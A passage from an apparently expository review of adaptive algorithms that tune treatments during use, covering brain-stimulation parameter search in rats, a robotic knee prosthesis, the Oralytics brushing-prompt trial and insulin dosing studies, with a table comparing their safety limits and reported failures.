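Response speed was also too narrow a measure. In most rats, the current that gave the fastest responses slightly reduced accuracy and made the rat slower to begin a trial. A somewhat weaker current improved all three measures in most rats, but an algorithm that optimised speed alone would have selected the stronger one.

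In rats, the effect of each current appeared in the same trial and disappeared when the current changed. In comparable human experiments, effects carry over from one trial to the next, so the team expects that judging each setting would take several trials.

### Why small effects push the search to the edges

Stimulation often has a small effect compared with the ordinary variation in a person's responses. *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* (Dastin-van Rijn and Widge, 2025) measured this with the *effect size*, the average change divided by the standard deviation of single measurements. The effect size averaged 0.42 across 42 studies of stimulation and drugs, and was below 0.2 in about a third of them. It was largest for brain activity and other bodily measures, and smallest for reaction times, at 0.27.

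By the usual statistical standards, detecting a difference between two settings takes about 32 trials of each if the effect size is 0.7, about 215 if it is 0.27, and about 1,600 if it is 0.1. A Bayesian search can need fewer trials because it shares information between neighbouring settings, but it also tends to search poorly when the data are this noisy.

The Gaussian process's estimates are more uncertain at the edges of the allowed range, where points have neighbours on only one side. For example, if three neighbouring settings are tried once each, with a kernel value of 0.8 between neighbours and noise as large as the effect, the remaining variance is 0.32 at the middle setting and 0.40 at the outer two. An algorithm that favours uncertain settings will therefore try the outer ones first. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge found that the difference in uncertainty between the edges and the middle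 grows with the number of trials and the number of settings to tune.

The worst doses to test in a patient are those at the ends of the range. The lowest are close to zero and do nothing, and the highest are at the safety limit. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge point out that slightly too much current in the wrong place can cause a seizure.

The researchers simulated searches over the strength and length of the pulse, with 1,200 trials per simulated patient. Standard methods worked well when the effect size was above 0.3, but at 0.1 the best of them found settings with only 22% of the possible benefit. The researchers then used a kernel that treats the edges as already known, so testing them gives the algorithm no information, and stretched the range so that the safety limit coincided with an edge. At the same effect size, these changes raised the share of the possible benefit to 70%. The early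 trials improved most, with the best method reaching 65% of the benefit early in the search, compared with 7% before the changes.

The simulations gave the algorithm the true safety limit, which doctors rarely know for a particular patient. SafeOpt does not need the limit in advance, but it has to test the edge of the safe set to find it. A designer therefore has to either know the limit beforehand or use more trials to find it. Avoiding the edges can also make the search miss the best setting. Several rats responded fastest near the maximum current, and Dastin-van Rijn and colleagues had adjusted their model so that the search could still find such settings.

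### Ten minutes on a robotic knee

A motorised knee prosthesis has to push and yield at the right moments in each step, and a specialist normally adjusts it by hand for each user. Yue Wen, Jennie Si and colleagues reported in 2020 that a reinforcement learning algorithm could make these adjustments while the person walked on a treadmill. It adjusted 12 settings at once to bring the knee's movement closer to a target pattern. The algorithm reached the target in an average of 300 strides, or about 10 minutes of walking. It did better when it started from what it had learned in an earlier session with the same person.

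The study had two participants, one with an amputation and one without, so it cannot show how often a user might stumble during tuning. Its main lesson for other treatments is that an algorithm's learning speed depends on how quickly it gets feedback. Each stride shows within about two seconds whether the last change helped, whereas 300 mealtime insulin updates take 100 days at three meals a day. ABBA's simulation contained about as many mealtime updates as the knee algorithm had strides, but they were spread over 90 days, during which a person's needs could change.

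### Toothbrushing prompts and the use of backups

Oralytics is the clearest example of an online reinforcement learning algorithm running by itself in a clinical trial. Twice a day, it decided whether to send each participant, all of whom were at risk of dental disease, a message encouraging them to brush. About 80 people took part for 70 days each, so the algorithm made about 11,000 decisions in all. It updated its policy every week using the pooled data of all participants.

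At every decision, the algorithm calculated the probability of sending a prompt and then used that probability to decide at random whether to send one. The designers kept the probability between 20% and 80%, so that even a participant who seemed to respond badly to prompts received some of them. This reduces performance somewhat, but the algorithm keeps exploring in case a person's habits change. The data are also far more useful than hospital records, because the researchers know the exact probability of each action and do not have to guess why a participant got a prompt.

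Trella and colleagues describe the trial's monitoring plan, which assumed that parts of the system would fail. A participant's phone could receive new instructions only when the person opened the app, so the algorithm sent a schedule for the full 70 days, and the phone followed it until a newer one arrived. The designers also prepared three fallback methods for faults such as missing data, and the trial had to use all three. Staff would not have learned of such faults from the brushing results alone, because a system that sends the wrong prompts still appears to work.

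An unnecessary prompt takes a few seconds of a participant's attention and perhaps some of their patience with the app, so the trial is poor evidence about failures in dosing. Its engineering carries over well, though. A dosing algorithm needs daily checks and fallbacks at least as much, and it has to record the probabilities with which it chose each dose so that it can be evaluated afterwards. The long backup schedule needs more care, because a dose schedule calculated two months ago could be dangerous after a change in weight or a new drug. A better backup would be the last settings a doctor approved, used with a current glucose reading.

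The 20% floor is also hard to transfer to insulin dosing. A person who takes insulin with three meals a day makes about 1,100 dosing decisions a year. If the algorithm had to choose, one time in five, the dose it estimated to be worse, the person would get about 220 such doses a year. That might meet the test of equipoise if the choice were between 5 and 6 units, but not between 5 and 10. Pooling data across patients is also a problem, because insulin needs differ severalfold between people. Other patients' data can give the algorithm a sensible starting point for a new patient, but it then has to learn from that patient.

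### Why so few failures?

The table compares four studies that lasted longer than a single session.

| Study | Learned from | Limits on the algorithm | Failures reported | Who could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA in simulation, Panagiotou and colleagues | 202 virtual adults, 90 days each | Half to double the doctor's starting settings | About 11 lows per person | Nobody; virtual adults followed all advice |
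| Weekly insulin settings, Kobayati and colleagues | 42 adults, 12 weeks each | Review of changes above 30% | No severe lows, no ketoacidosis | The participant and the clinical team |
| Brain stimulation, Dastin-van Rijn and colleagues | 6 rats, 775 trials each | Maximum of 350 microamps | Slightly lower accuracy at some settings | The researchers |
| Oralytics | About 80 adults, 140 decisions each | Two actions, each with a probability of 20% to 80% | Technical faults that needed all three fallbacks | Study staff, through daily checks |

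Three of these studies involved living subjects, and none reported serious harm caused by the algorithm. Details in the studies suggest that factors other than the learning methods could explain this.

In the rat study, most of the protection came from the cap on the current. Sessions that spread currents evenly over the allowed range, without any learning, also stayed within it. The algorithm made the search faster, but a random search under the same cap would have exposed the rats to similar currents. Oralytics also limited risk through its choice of actions, neither of which could injure anyone.

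ABBA's limits allow up to four times the right mealtime dose, so they cannot explain its good results in simulation. The virtual adults did well because ABBA changed doses in proportion to the measured errors and reversed direction after a low. To test this in a simulator, researchers could pick settings at random within ABBA's limits for some virtual adults, use only the fixed rule for others, and compare both groups with the full algorithm. Random settings would probably cause many severe lows. If the fixed rule alone did nearly as well as ABBA, the safety would come from cautious feedback, which conventional controllers already have.

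The McGill trial had the highest stakes, but it was short, with 9.7 patient-years from 42 users. None of them had a severe low, and neither did anyone in the comparison group. At a rate of one severe low per ten patient-years, there would be a 38% chance of seeing none in that time. If the algorithm had doubled the rate, the chance would still be 14%. The trial also excluded anyone who had had a severe low in the previous month.

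Human supervision is the hardest factor to assess. The McGill clinicians reviewed 50 large changes and altered none, so their review prevented nothing that the trial could record. The participants' 41 overrides may have prevented some lows or delayed useful changes. To find out, researchers would have to record the dose each person would have received without the override and estimate its effect from that person's own data, and the estimate would be uncertain.
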